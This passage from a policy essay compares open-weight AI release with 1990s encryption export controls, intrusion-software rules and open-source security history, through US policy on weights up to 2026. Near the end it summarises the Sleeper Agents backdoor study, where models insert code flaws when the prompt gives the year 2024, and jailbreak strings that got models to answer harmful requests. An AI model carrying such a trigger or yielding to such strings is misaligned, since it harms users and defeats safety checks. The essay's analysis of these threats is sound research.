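On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first. Rozenshtein (2024) writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, Bernstein then challenged the new rules too, and in 2003 the trial judge who had earlier ruled for him found that he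 lacked standing to sue. The government therefore won the final judgment, although the case is now famous as a defeat for the government.

A similar ruling is still in force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. But it chose an intermediate standard, under which the government must show that a restriction addresses a real harm and serves an important interest. The court added that national security could outweigh free speech, and returned the case to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

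### Why the government gave in

Vice President Al Gore announced the policy change on 16 September 1999, and it took effect the following January. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export any encryption to customers outside government, and sell retail products to governments as well. People could publish open source code online if they notified the government. USIA (2000), a US government information service, reported that restrictions remained on sales to seven countries on the terrorism list, including Iran and North Korea.

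Fear of the courts was probably one reason the government loosened its export rules. Gore spoke four months after Bernstein's victory, and Diffie and Landau think officials were anxious to keep the case away from the Supreme Court. But Bernstein's victory depended on how scientists use source code, and the new rules also lifted controls on finished commercial products such as web browsers. If the government had only wanted to avoid losing in court, it could have lifted controls on source code alone.

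Commercial pressure better explains why the change was so broad. Online shopping needed encryption. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and Gore, who was running for president, wanted support from Silicon Valley. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, which companies were reluctant to make if they couldn't export it.

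Foreign supply strengthened the commercial argument. In June 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In June 2000, after Gore's announcement, the European Union decided to end most of its own controls, which prompted Washington to loosen its rules again that year for sales to Europe and several allies.

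Officials had decided that the drawbacks of controlling ordinary encryption products outweighed the benefits, but they kept the controls they valued most. The new rules still restricted equipment for large communications networks, the main targets of American eavesdropping, and many sales to foreign governments. These restrictions fit poorly with the idea that officials gave up because control was technically hopeless.

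The new policy survived the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few weeks later, Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption, but he found no support and soon dropped the idea. There was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers avoid detection. If investigators found that an open model had helped terrorists kill thousands of people, the commercial case for releasing weights might not prevail so easily.

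### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls, yet they conclude that the controls kept encryption from spreading widely for forty of the fifty years they were in place. For much of that time few civilians wanted encryption, so this was easy to do. The 1990s are a better test. Anyone abroad could download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke the 40-bit encryption of a Netscape browser session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

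Export rules were one obstacle to encryption on the web, but it was also awkward to set up, and many website owners saw little need for it. Firefox users did not load half their web pages over encrypted connections until January 2017, 17 years after export rules were relaxed.

Delaying ordinary users' adoption of encryption helped the NSA because it collected messages in bulk. Its equipment had to select or skip each message in a fraction of a second. If only a few people used encryption, the encryption alone marked their messages as interesting. Widespread use of even weak encryption would have given the NSA too much to sort. The policy could therefore succeed even while determined people used PGP.

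Like the research on gun permits, this success is better evidence for rules against casual misuse of AI than for rules meant to stop terrorists.

### The cost of weakened versions

Software makers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into their products so they could sell them to foreign customers. Many servers still supported it in 2015, long after the law had stopped requiring it. Researchers found two ways to make modern browsers use it.

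In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a type of encryption. An attacker between them could change the browser's request so that it asked for an export-grade key. The website would then send a 512-bit RSA key, which is much too short to be secure, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could work out the secret part of the key in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing, then read and alter the traffic. Just over a quarter of all websites offering encrypted connections supported such keys.

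Logjam, announced in May, used a similar trick against another method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. After a week of preparatory work on that number, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute. This exposed about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites to attack.

These flaws are a strong argument against deliberately weakening defensive products, but a weaker one against withholding a model. A website that accepts an export-grade key exposes its visitors to attack, whereas withholding a model does not add a vulnerability to anyone's computer. The closer parallel is a rule that leaves defenders with weaker tools, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face. EFF made a related complaint in June 2026 about the export controls on two of Anthropic's models, citing security experts who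 said the rules kept the best tools from people repairing software.

### Controls on hacking tools

Software that breaks into computers is more like a dangerous AI model than encryption is, and governments have tried to control such software too. In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". Western companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and activists.

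The agreement covered systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the agreement and received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Security researchers explained that reporting a flaw to a software maker often means showing how an attacker could exploit it. If the maker was in another country, the researcher might need a licence to report the flaw. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the complexity of obeying the rules.

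The Commerce Department dropped its proposal and the United States asked for changes. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted knowledge shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The American rules took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The researchers objected to how the rules described the dangerous item, not to controls as futile. Their experience suggests that a rule defining dangerous weights by capabilities such as finding software flaws would also cover many models that defenders need. An exemption based on purpose is possible when two known parties exchange a report, but it is much less useful for weights that anyone can download.

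The rules also exempted information that was already public, or that its author was about to publish. A researcher could publish an attack method without a licence, but might have needed one to describe it privately to the foreign company whose product was at risk. Export controls on AI could create the same bad incentive if they restricted private sharing of a model but exempted public release.

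### How well the comparison fits weights

Published weights can spread as freely as PGP did. A ban on releasing them would also restrict law-abiding companies and universities first. Foreign suppliers already exist, so if only the United States stopped its developers from publishing, people could download a Chinese model instead. This is a strong objection to an American ban, but it depends on what Chinese companies are currently willing to publish.

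Corgea's post also says that "the math is public", but the comparison with encryption fails on this point. Zimmermann could write PGP because academics had published the methods. A few good programmers in any country could do the same, which is why there were so many foreign encryption products. The mathematics of AI models is largely public too, but nobody can work out a model's weights from it. The weights come from training, and only a few companies can afford to train a leading model.

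Today, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could therefore cut off most of the supply of strong open models, whereas no agreement between two governments in the 1990s could have stopped programmers everywhere from writing encryption software. Just Security warns that American policy relies on old assumptions about where technology's chokepoints are, and falling training costs are a good reason to expect this chokepoint to weaken.

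AI models also differ from encryption in that most people can get what they want from a model without holding its weights, because a company can offer it as a service. Encryption works best on the user's own device, because a company that encrypts messages for its customers can usually read them. Restricting encryption software therefore deprived people of most of its value, whereas the public loses less when weights are restricted. For a dissident who can't trust the company, though, the loss is as serious as it was with encryption.

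| | Strong encryption | Intrusion software | Weights of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make an equivalent? | A few programmers, from published papers | Specialists who know of an unrepaired flaw | A few well-funded companies |
| Would a hosted service do instead? | Usually not | For many buyers | For most users |
| What can it do to other people's computers? | Very little | Break into them | Help secure them or break into them |

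Another difference is that encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model can also be used to attack others. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages, which is what worried the police, but one person's encryption doesn't make another person's email easier to read. A National Research Council panel concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Because the panel was judging a defensive tool, its conclusion doesn't tell us whether publishing a model with offensive uses would do more good than harm.

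### Are model weights speech?

The code-as-speech cases could limit the US government's power to restrict the release of weights, even if weights and encryption have different effects. EFF, whose lawyers helped represent Bernstein, says efforts to restrict access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old encryption controls. Gomes goes further but overstates the law, writing that courts have consistently treated code as expressive speech and that limits on publishing it must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. In *Junger*, the appeals court applied a less demanding test, and in 2001 another appeals court used the same test to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

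*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are instructions for a machine and that people don't use them to exchange ideas. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing by looking at a list of billions of numbers. Snuffle's source code filled less than four pages, while the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek R1 would fill 671 million pages at 1,000 numbers a page.

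Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to answer the claim that weights are speech because they convey information about themselves. A padlock isn't speech, even though handing one to someone is an excellent way to explain how it works. If it were, the First Amendment would cover every object. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights as a protest or when a restriction stops people from using models to express themselves. He thinks the second case is rare because most people use models through a company's service.

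The lawyer Michel Paradis gives the strongest reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates the algorithms that run a language model, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. The weights encode a huge collection of human writing that the developer selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would describe the world differently from one trained only on transcripts from its rival MSNBC, and Paradis argues that this difference reflects the developers' editorial judgement.

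He also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its raw form. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the pits on a compact disc, but a ban on the disc would still restrict music. This is a good answer to the claim that unreadable numbers can't be speech. It works best against a law that tells developers which opinions their models may express, as China's rules do.

This argument works less well against a law that restricts a model because it can break into computer networks, since such a law would apply equally to models trained on Fox News and on MSNBC. But Rozenshtein's reliance on hosted services also has a weakness, because a government can put pressure on the few companies that provide them. Someone who holds the weights can keep using a model that officials dislike.

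Even if Paradis is right, the government could still restrict some weights. Under strict scrutiny it would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule, and he notes that national security laws have sometimes met that standard. In *The Once and Future Fable 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the law already regulates many things that are technically speech.

The most recent appeals ruling supports Rozenshtein's approach. In February 2026, in a case about files for printing guns, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not automatically cover all code. It told courts to consider what kind of code is involved, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, what it is for and what, if anything, it expresses. Purely functional code gets no protection. Under this test, a scientist who publishes a small model's weights so that colleagues can check a finding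 would have a stronger claim to protection than a company that releases the weights of a general-purpose product.

The gun-file publishers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, saying that the appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and the Court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

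Export law gives publishers some protection for now. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the Commerce Department's rules exempt software already widely available, an exception that reflects free-speech values. The department could rewrite that exception for weights. If it then required a licence to publish them, it could avoid the main faults the judges found in Bernstein's case by stating exactly which model abilities justify refusal, setting a firm deadline for each decision and letting developers appeal to a court.

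## Is releasing weights like sharing open-source software?

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle so that other cryptographers could read it, criticise it and build on it. Programmers share open-source software for much the same reasons. The source code is public, and the licence lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. Volunteers and rival companies have built the Linux operating system together since 1991. It runs most web servers and, as the core of Android, most phones.

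Governments have restricted pathogens, nuclear weapons, guns and encryption, but they have mostly left open-source software alone, with excellent results. Comparing open weights to open-source software therefore appeals to people who don't want governments to restrict open weights.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On the 24th Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in his first post on X. The 25 original signers, including Microsoft, begin with the software pioneers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. They argue that open weights, like open-source software, can lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that nobody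 controls weights after release, but say that defenders need models as capable as the advanced AI attackers will use. They cite open-source software as evidence that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

The history doesn't quite fit the letter's purpose. The pioneers of the 1980s were arguing with companies that kept code secret, not with a government that wanted to stop people from sharing it. Their success shows what sharing can achieve, but not what a government should do when something people share might be dangerous.

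Reports conflict over who signed the letter because the list kept growing. On the first day, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270 signers, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic and the Open Source Initiative never joined, although the Initiative's director opposes restrictions on open weights in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026). That newsletter also lists the letter as news from Microsoft, a sponsor.

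Many signers would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and companies such as Replit build products on other people's models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suspects that OpenAI, which mostly sells access to closed models, was worried about officials deciding which models a company may offer. Signing also required little of the signers, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

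Anthropic, which also sells closed models, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He says the company has never advocated a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees that they widen access and increase competition. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

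Mark Zuckerberg had made the comparison in more detail two years earlier, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Large companies had once built their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, but Linux eventually overtook them. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones in the same way, and argued that they would also be safer. He acknowledged that selling access to models was not Meta's business model.

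### What counts as open-source AI

People coined the term "open source" in 1998, and for software its meaning is fairly settled. For AI it isn't, because a developer can publish some of what went into a model and keep the rest. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish three things:

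- the weights and other settings that training produced
- all the code used to train and run the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself if they can't share it, as with private medical records. Purists object that nobody can exactly replicate a model without its data. Pragmatists answer that the data sets are enormous and often contain other people's copyrighted work.

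In May 2026, G7 ministers proposed four categories of openness instead of one boundary. The two most open categories require the training code as well as the weights. Of the other two, "open weights" means the weights have an open-source licence, and "weights available" means the licence restricts how people may use them. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) applied the scheme to 40 downloadable models. Half were "open weights", half were "weights available", and none qualified as open source. The OLMo and Pythia model families come with their data and code, but RedMonk left them out because they weren't competitive.

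So the leading models that people compare to open-source software don't meet the definition. Their missing training materials matter more than their stricter licences, which a company can quickly rewrite.

### Can outsiders improve a model?

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) tests Zuckerberg's comparison against the way programmers work. It identifies two practices that made open-source software successful. The first is the pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into the shared version. Intel and AMD, for example, send Linux the code that makes it work well on their chips, which benefits everyone else who uses those chips. The second is the fork, a copy of a project that somebody develops in a different direction. Apple built Darwin, the core of its Mac operating system, from open-source code.

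Nobel and colleagues argue that people can't contribute changes to a model or truly fork it with the weights alone. To propose a change confidently, a contributor has to be able to predict its effect, which they think requires experiments with the training data. A true fork requires the ability to change the model's basic design, which they say is impossible with only the weights. Training compresses the data and loses some of it for good, much as nobody can work out the exact recipe from a finished cake. They conclude that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

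The Open Source Initiative disagrees that training data is the equivalent of source code. A programmer changes Linux by editing its source code, but someone who wants to change a trained model usually fine-tunes the weights and doesn't necessarily go back to the data. By this argument, outsiders who have the weights already have much of what they need to change the model.

Research supports the reply more than Nobel and colleagues allow. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned models from Meta and Alibaba on answers written by its own R1, which made them much better at mathematics. Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, even found a rough equivalent of merging two contributions. If two people fine-tune the same model for different tasks, someone else can combine their work by simple addition:

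merged weights = original weights + (first person's weights − original weights) + (second person's weights − original weights)

People usually scale the changes down before adding them. The merged model keeps much of both skills, but it tends to lose more of each as more changes are added. Other researchers have changed a model's design without its training data. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Wang and colleagues replaced many of a Llama model's layers with layers of a different kind, reused some of the old weights, and trained the result on far less data than the original needed.

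Open-weight models still differ from open-source software in some ways. A maintainer can read a proposed change to Linux and see what it does, but a change to a model's weights is a list of billions of small adjustments that people can judge only by testing. Contributions to a model also don't accumulate as they do in software. Linux still contains code that volunteers wrote decades ago, but when a developer trains a new model from scratch, everyone who fine-tuned the old one has to start again.

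Publishing the training data wouldn't remove this difference. A volunteer with the source code can rebuild Linux on an ordinary computer, but retraining a leading model costs more than almost any outsider can pay. The comparison is therefore strongest for adapting models and building products on them, and weakest for producing the next generation. In 2024, Zuckerberg predicted that future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry. Two years later, the open model that alarmed Washington was Kimi K3, which was built by Moonshot, another large developer, and not by volunteers working on Llama.

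### Competition and who pays

Free software can make a market more competitive without destroying it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that Linux, which does many of the same things as Windows and Apple's macOS, became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud computing business. Companies stopped making money from the free software itself and began making it from what they sold alongside it. Stout expects the same of AI. Nvidia is enthusiastic about free models because they increase demand for the chips it sells.

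Prices suggest that the effect has begun. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), citing Mozilla, reports that open models account for 20 per cent of usage, measured by the amount of text they process, but only 4 per cent of revenue. Open models therefore bring in about a sixth as much money as closed ones for the same amount of text.

This is good for customers, but it leaves less money to pay for the next model. Many companies share the cost of Linux by paying their own programmers to contribute, whereas a single developer usually pays to train a model and can stop releasing weights whenever its plans change. When a company abandons an open-source program, other people can continue developing it from the latest version. They can also keep fine-tuning the last model in an abandoned family, but it will soon fall behind newer ones.

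Open code doesn't guarantee independence either. Nobel and colleagues give the example of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Microsoft's Edge and other browsers are built largely on it, which gives Google great influence over how the web develops. About 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of the site's downloads, so a few developers' choices about training could spread just as widely.

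### Do many reviewers make software safer?

The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the security argument for open-source software in 1997 when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The argument is that if thousands of people can read the code, one of them will find each mistake. One objection is that attackers can read it too.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in 2002 that under idealised conditions, access to source code helps testers and attackers equally, so the two effects cancel out. In a large program with many flaws, some easier to find than others, the rate at which searchers find new flaws is inversely proportional to the testing already done. After *t* hours of testing, it is roughly *K*/*t* per hour, where *K* is a constant. Suppose hiding the source code makes every hour of searching λ times less productive for testers and attackers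 alike. Then *t* hours of testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours with the source, so more flaws remain, and a searcher with the source would find them at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But an attacker without the source works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to *K*/*t*.

Real projects don't meet these conditions exactly. A company's own testers can see its closed code, for instance, so secrecy may hinder attackers more than defenders. An open project may attract many reviewers or almost none. Anderson's result therefore implies that whether openness improves security depends on the project, and studies of real software mostly support this. Guido Schryen compared 17 widely used open and closed programs in 2011 and found no significant difference in how often people reported flaws or how well the makers patched them. In 2009 Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files in a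 version of Linux were 16 times more likely to contain a security flaw if nine or more developers had changed them. The extra developers clearly hadn't eliminated the flaws, though they may not have caused them, because important, complicated files attract both more developers and more mistakes.

Open-source projects do seem to fix flaws faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that open-source projects released patches faster than companies with closed code. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other people's software, reported that between 2019 and 2021 Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix the flaws it found, compared with 83 days for Microsoft.

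Some of the worst flaws in open-source software were in code that hardly anybody was checking. Heartbleed, announced in April 2014, was a mistake in OpenSSL, which much of the internet relied on to encrypt traffic. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and secret keys. The faulty code had been public for more than two years. The OpenSSL project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

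In November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a security flaw, later named Log4Shell, in Log4j, a free tool that programs use to keep records of events. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. The flaw came from a feature that volunteers had added in 2013. Log4j was inside so many other products that many organisations didn't know they had it. A US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

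Both of these were accidents, but the flaw in xz, a file-compression program, was deliberate. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz and winning the trust of its tired volunteer maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor in March, before most systems had installed the new version.

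Supporters of openness can fairly say that Freund found the backdoor because he could examine the code. But Jia Tan had hidden the main part of it in compressed test files, which reviewers don't read. A model's weights are all numbers, which nobody can read the way they read code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Anyone who downloads weights can test them, but may never try the prompt that sets off a backdoor.

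### A flaw and a misuse

The history of open-source software supports the idea that outside reviewers can make a product safer for its users. But critics of open weights mostly fear that a user will deliberately harm other people.

The victims of Heartbleed included the people who ran the websites. After researchers reported the flaw, OpenSSL's developers published a corrected version. Website owners installed it to protect themselves, and each installation left attackers with one fewer target.

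Suppose a researcher finds that an open-weight model will help plan an attack on a hospital's computers. The developer trains a new version that refuses and publishes it too. Honest users may well switch, but they weren't going to attack the hospital. The attacker has no reason to switch and keeps the old copy. The hospital can't protect itself by installing the new model, because it may never have used the old one.

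| | Flaw in software | Flaw in a model that harms its user | Deliberate misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Heartbleed | Bad medical advice | An attack on a hospital's computers |
| Who suffers? | Mostly people who run or rely on the software | Mostly people who use the model | Other people |
| Does the person with the old copy want the repair? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What can outside reviewers do? | Find the mistake and correct it | Detect the problem and often reduce it by fine-tuning | Warn possible victims |

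The letter's signers write that outsiders can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They are right about the middle column, which matters because bad advice and hidden backdoors could hurt many people. Outsiders who study open models can even help users of closed ones. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. Those models' developers could then fix them for every user.

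Outside review can also reduce misuse indirectly. If researchers learn that an open model is good at exploiting a certain kind of mistake, programmers can look for that mistake in their own software. Fixing it there works whichever version of the model an attacker keeps. The security claim therefore depends on how quickly people can repair everything attackers might target with a model.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

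PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. Every version since 2012 was vulnerable. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one flaw appeared when a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave some internal data incomplete and later treat it as valid.

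Human reviewers had come close to finding the attack two years earlier. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP, although the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says that a limited budget confined the audit to the most critical code. One of the auditors, Mihail Kirov, reported two problems in the relevant part of PHP but classed one of them as a crash. Tolmo writes in *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks in 2026. By then, searching the unchanged code took much less work.

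PHP's developers had not fixed the defect in the meantime. Some possible fixes might have broken existing programs, while others would have required changes to many add-ons maintained by different people. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

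Researchers at the company Calif found the flaws in August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, because such models can quickly turn a known flaw into an attack. Details leaked the day before the patches were released, and the PHP Foundation accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the secrecy agreement, according to *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution.

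OpenAI said that AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). That may be true, but Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the patches, and developers were still preparing a fix for it on 19 November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026).

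This case offers supporters of open weights some encouragement, because AI helped defenders find a dangerous flaw in software that anyone can read. But the researchers used a closed model, and its developer had chosen who could use it. If an equally capable model had been free to download in August, more defenders could have searched PHP for flaws, but so could every attacker. Finding the flaw was also no longer the hard part, because the 2024 auditors had already pointed to the right code. PHP didn't have enough people to agree on a repair and test it. A model that writes patches might have helped, though somebody would still have had to decide which existing programs to break.

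### Secrecy, publication and a deadline

The attempt to keep the PHP flaws secret until the patches were ready followed a practice called coordinated disclosure, which grew out of a long dispute over whether to publish security flaws at all. In 1851 an American locksmith, Alfred Hobbs, caused an uproar by picking two famous English locks in London. His defenders said that thieves already knew more about locks than anyone could teach them, which was an early argument about marginal risk.

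In computing, the first approach was to keep flaws secret. After a program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines in 1988, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to receive reports of flaws and pass them to software makers. Some makers did nothing for months or years, since customers couldn't complain about flaws they had never heard of. In 1993 frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people published flaws in full. Publishing them embarrassed companies into acting, but it also gave attackers instructions before a patch existed.

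The compromise was to set a deadline for publication. In 2000 the Carnegie Mellon centre announced that it would publish most flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the maker had fixed them. Project Zero chose 90 days in 2014. Since 2021, if the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero has usually waited another 30 days before publishing details, so that people have time to install the patch. The threat of publication seems to make companies release patches sooner. Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw became public, the chance of its maker releasing a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times.

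A developer could treat a powerful model similarly. It would first give access to people who maintain important software, let them use the model to find and repair flaws for a fixed period, and then publish the weights. This delay would be easier to keep than the PHP embargo, because the maintainers could use the model through the developer's service without holding a copy they might leak. OpenAI tried a simpler delay in 2019, when it released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages.

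Delaying a model's release would also do less than delaying the disclosure of a single flaw. Once PHP's developers fix a flaw, the patch removes it from every server that installs it. A model can keep finding flaws in new software, in old software that nobody has updated, and in programs whose owners never got early access. The developer would have to base the length of the delay on how fast people can fix flaws. For PHP, that was much slower than the two months between discovery and release might suggest, since the first warning came in 2024. The developer would also have to hope that no rival published an equally capable model first.

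Such a delay would help even less in biology. Amodei points out that producing and distributing a defence against a weaponised virus would take years even if all went well, far longer than any of these deadlines.

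## What has happened when governments acted on these comparisons for AI itself?

A developer delayed the full release of an AI model before any government tried to delay one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI noted that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish work that others could misuse, and called its decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

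The comparisons suggested being careful about publication, but OpenAI couldn't use them to work out how dangerous GPT-2 was. The delay didn't bind anyone else, and in August two researchers from Brown University published a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 did little visible harm after its release, so the caution was probably unnecessary for that model. That is weak evidence against staged release in general, because a developer that checks for danger will often find none. OpenAI released no more open-weight language models until August 2025, according to State of AI.

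### The 2024 decision to wait

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, received 332 public comments and reported the following July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

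NTIA based its conclusion on marginal risk, comparing open models with closed ones and with existing technology, partly to avoid restricting open models more tightly than equally risky systems. But there was little evidence either way, so a comparison with other digital technologies had a large influence on what would happen in the meantime. NTIA described its approach as following "longstanding U.S. government policies supporting widespread access to digital technologies". Someone who starts from those policies needs evidence to justify a restriction, whereas someone who starts from pathogens might want evidence before allowing a release.

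Biden's order had also defined the models NTIA was to study by what people could easily turn them into. For example, a model counted if someone could easily modify it to help a novice make a biological weapon, even if the developer had added safeguards. This test resembles the one American law applies to gun kits, though there is no evidence that officials borrowed it from gun law.

NTIA recognized that the main weakness of waiting is that evidence of a dangerous ability might appear only after somebody had released a model with that ability. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

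### A rule that exempted published weights

A few days earlier, the outgoing administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework tightened limits on advanced chips and added the first controls on model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the bureau treated the amount of computing as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

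The rule did not cover published weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption made marginal risk part of the law, since controlling a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. It also meant that the controls would loosen whenever anyone published a stronger model, even if the publisher was a Chinese company that American officials could not stop.

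Officials explained that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now, and that open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, well under half the threshold, so the exemption made no immediate difference to it. For later models, the rule could have encouraged some developers to publish weights rather than share them privately, the same bad incentive seen in the controls on intrusion software. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could send controlled weights to most destinations without a licence. Other developers subject to the rule might have needed one to share their weights with a single foreign hospital, but not to publish them worldwide.

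Existing export law can explain both the control on model weights and the exemption for published weights, whether or not officials were thinking of uranium or encryption. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, and officials added weights to that system. Export law also generally exempts published information, although officials had refused to extend that exception to encryption software in the 1990s.

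In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule, which means the controls on weights were never tested.

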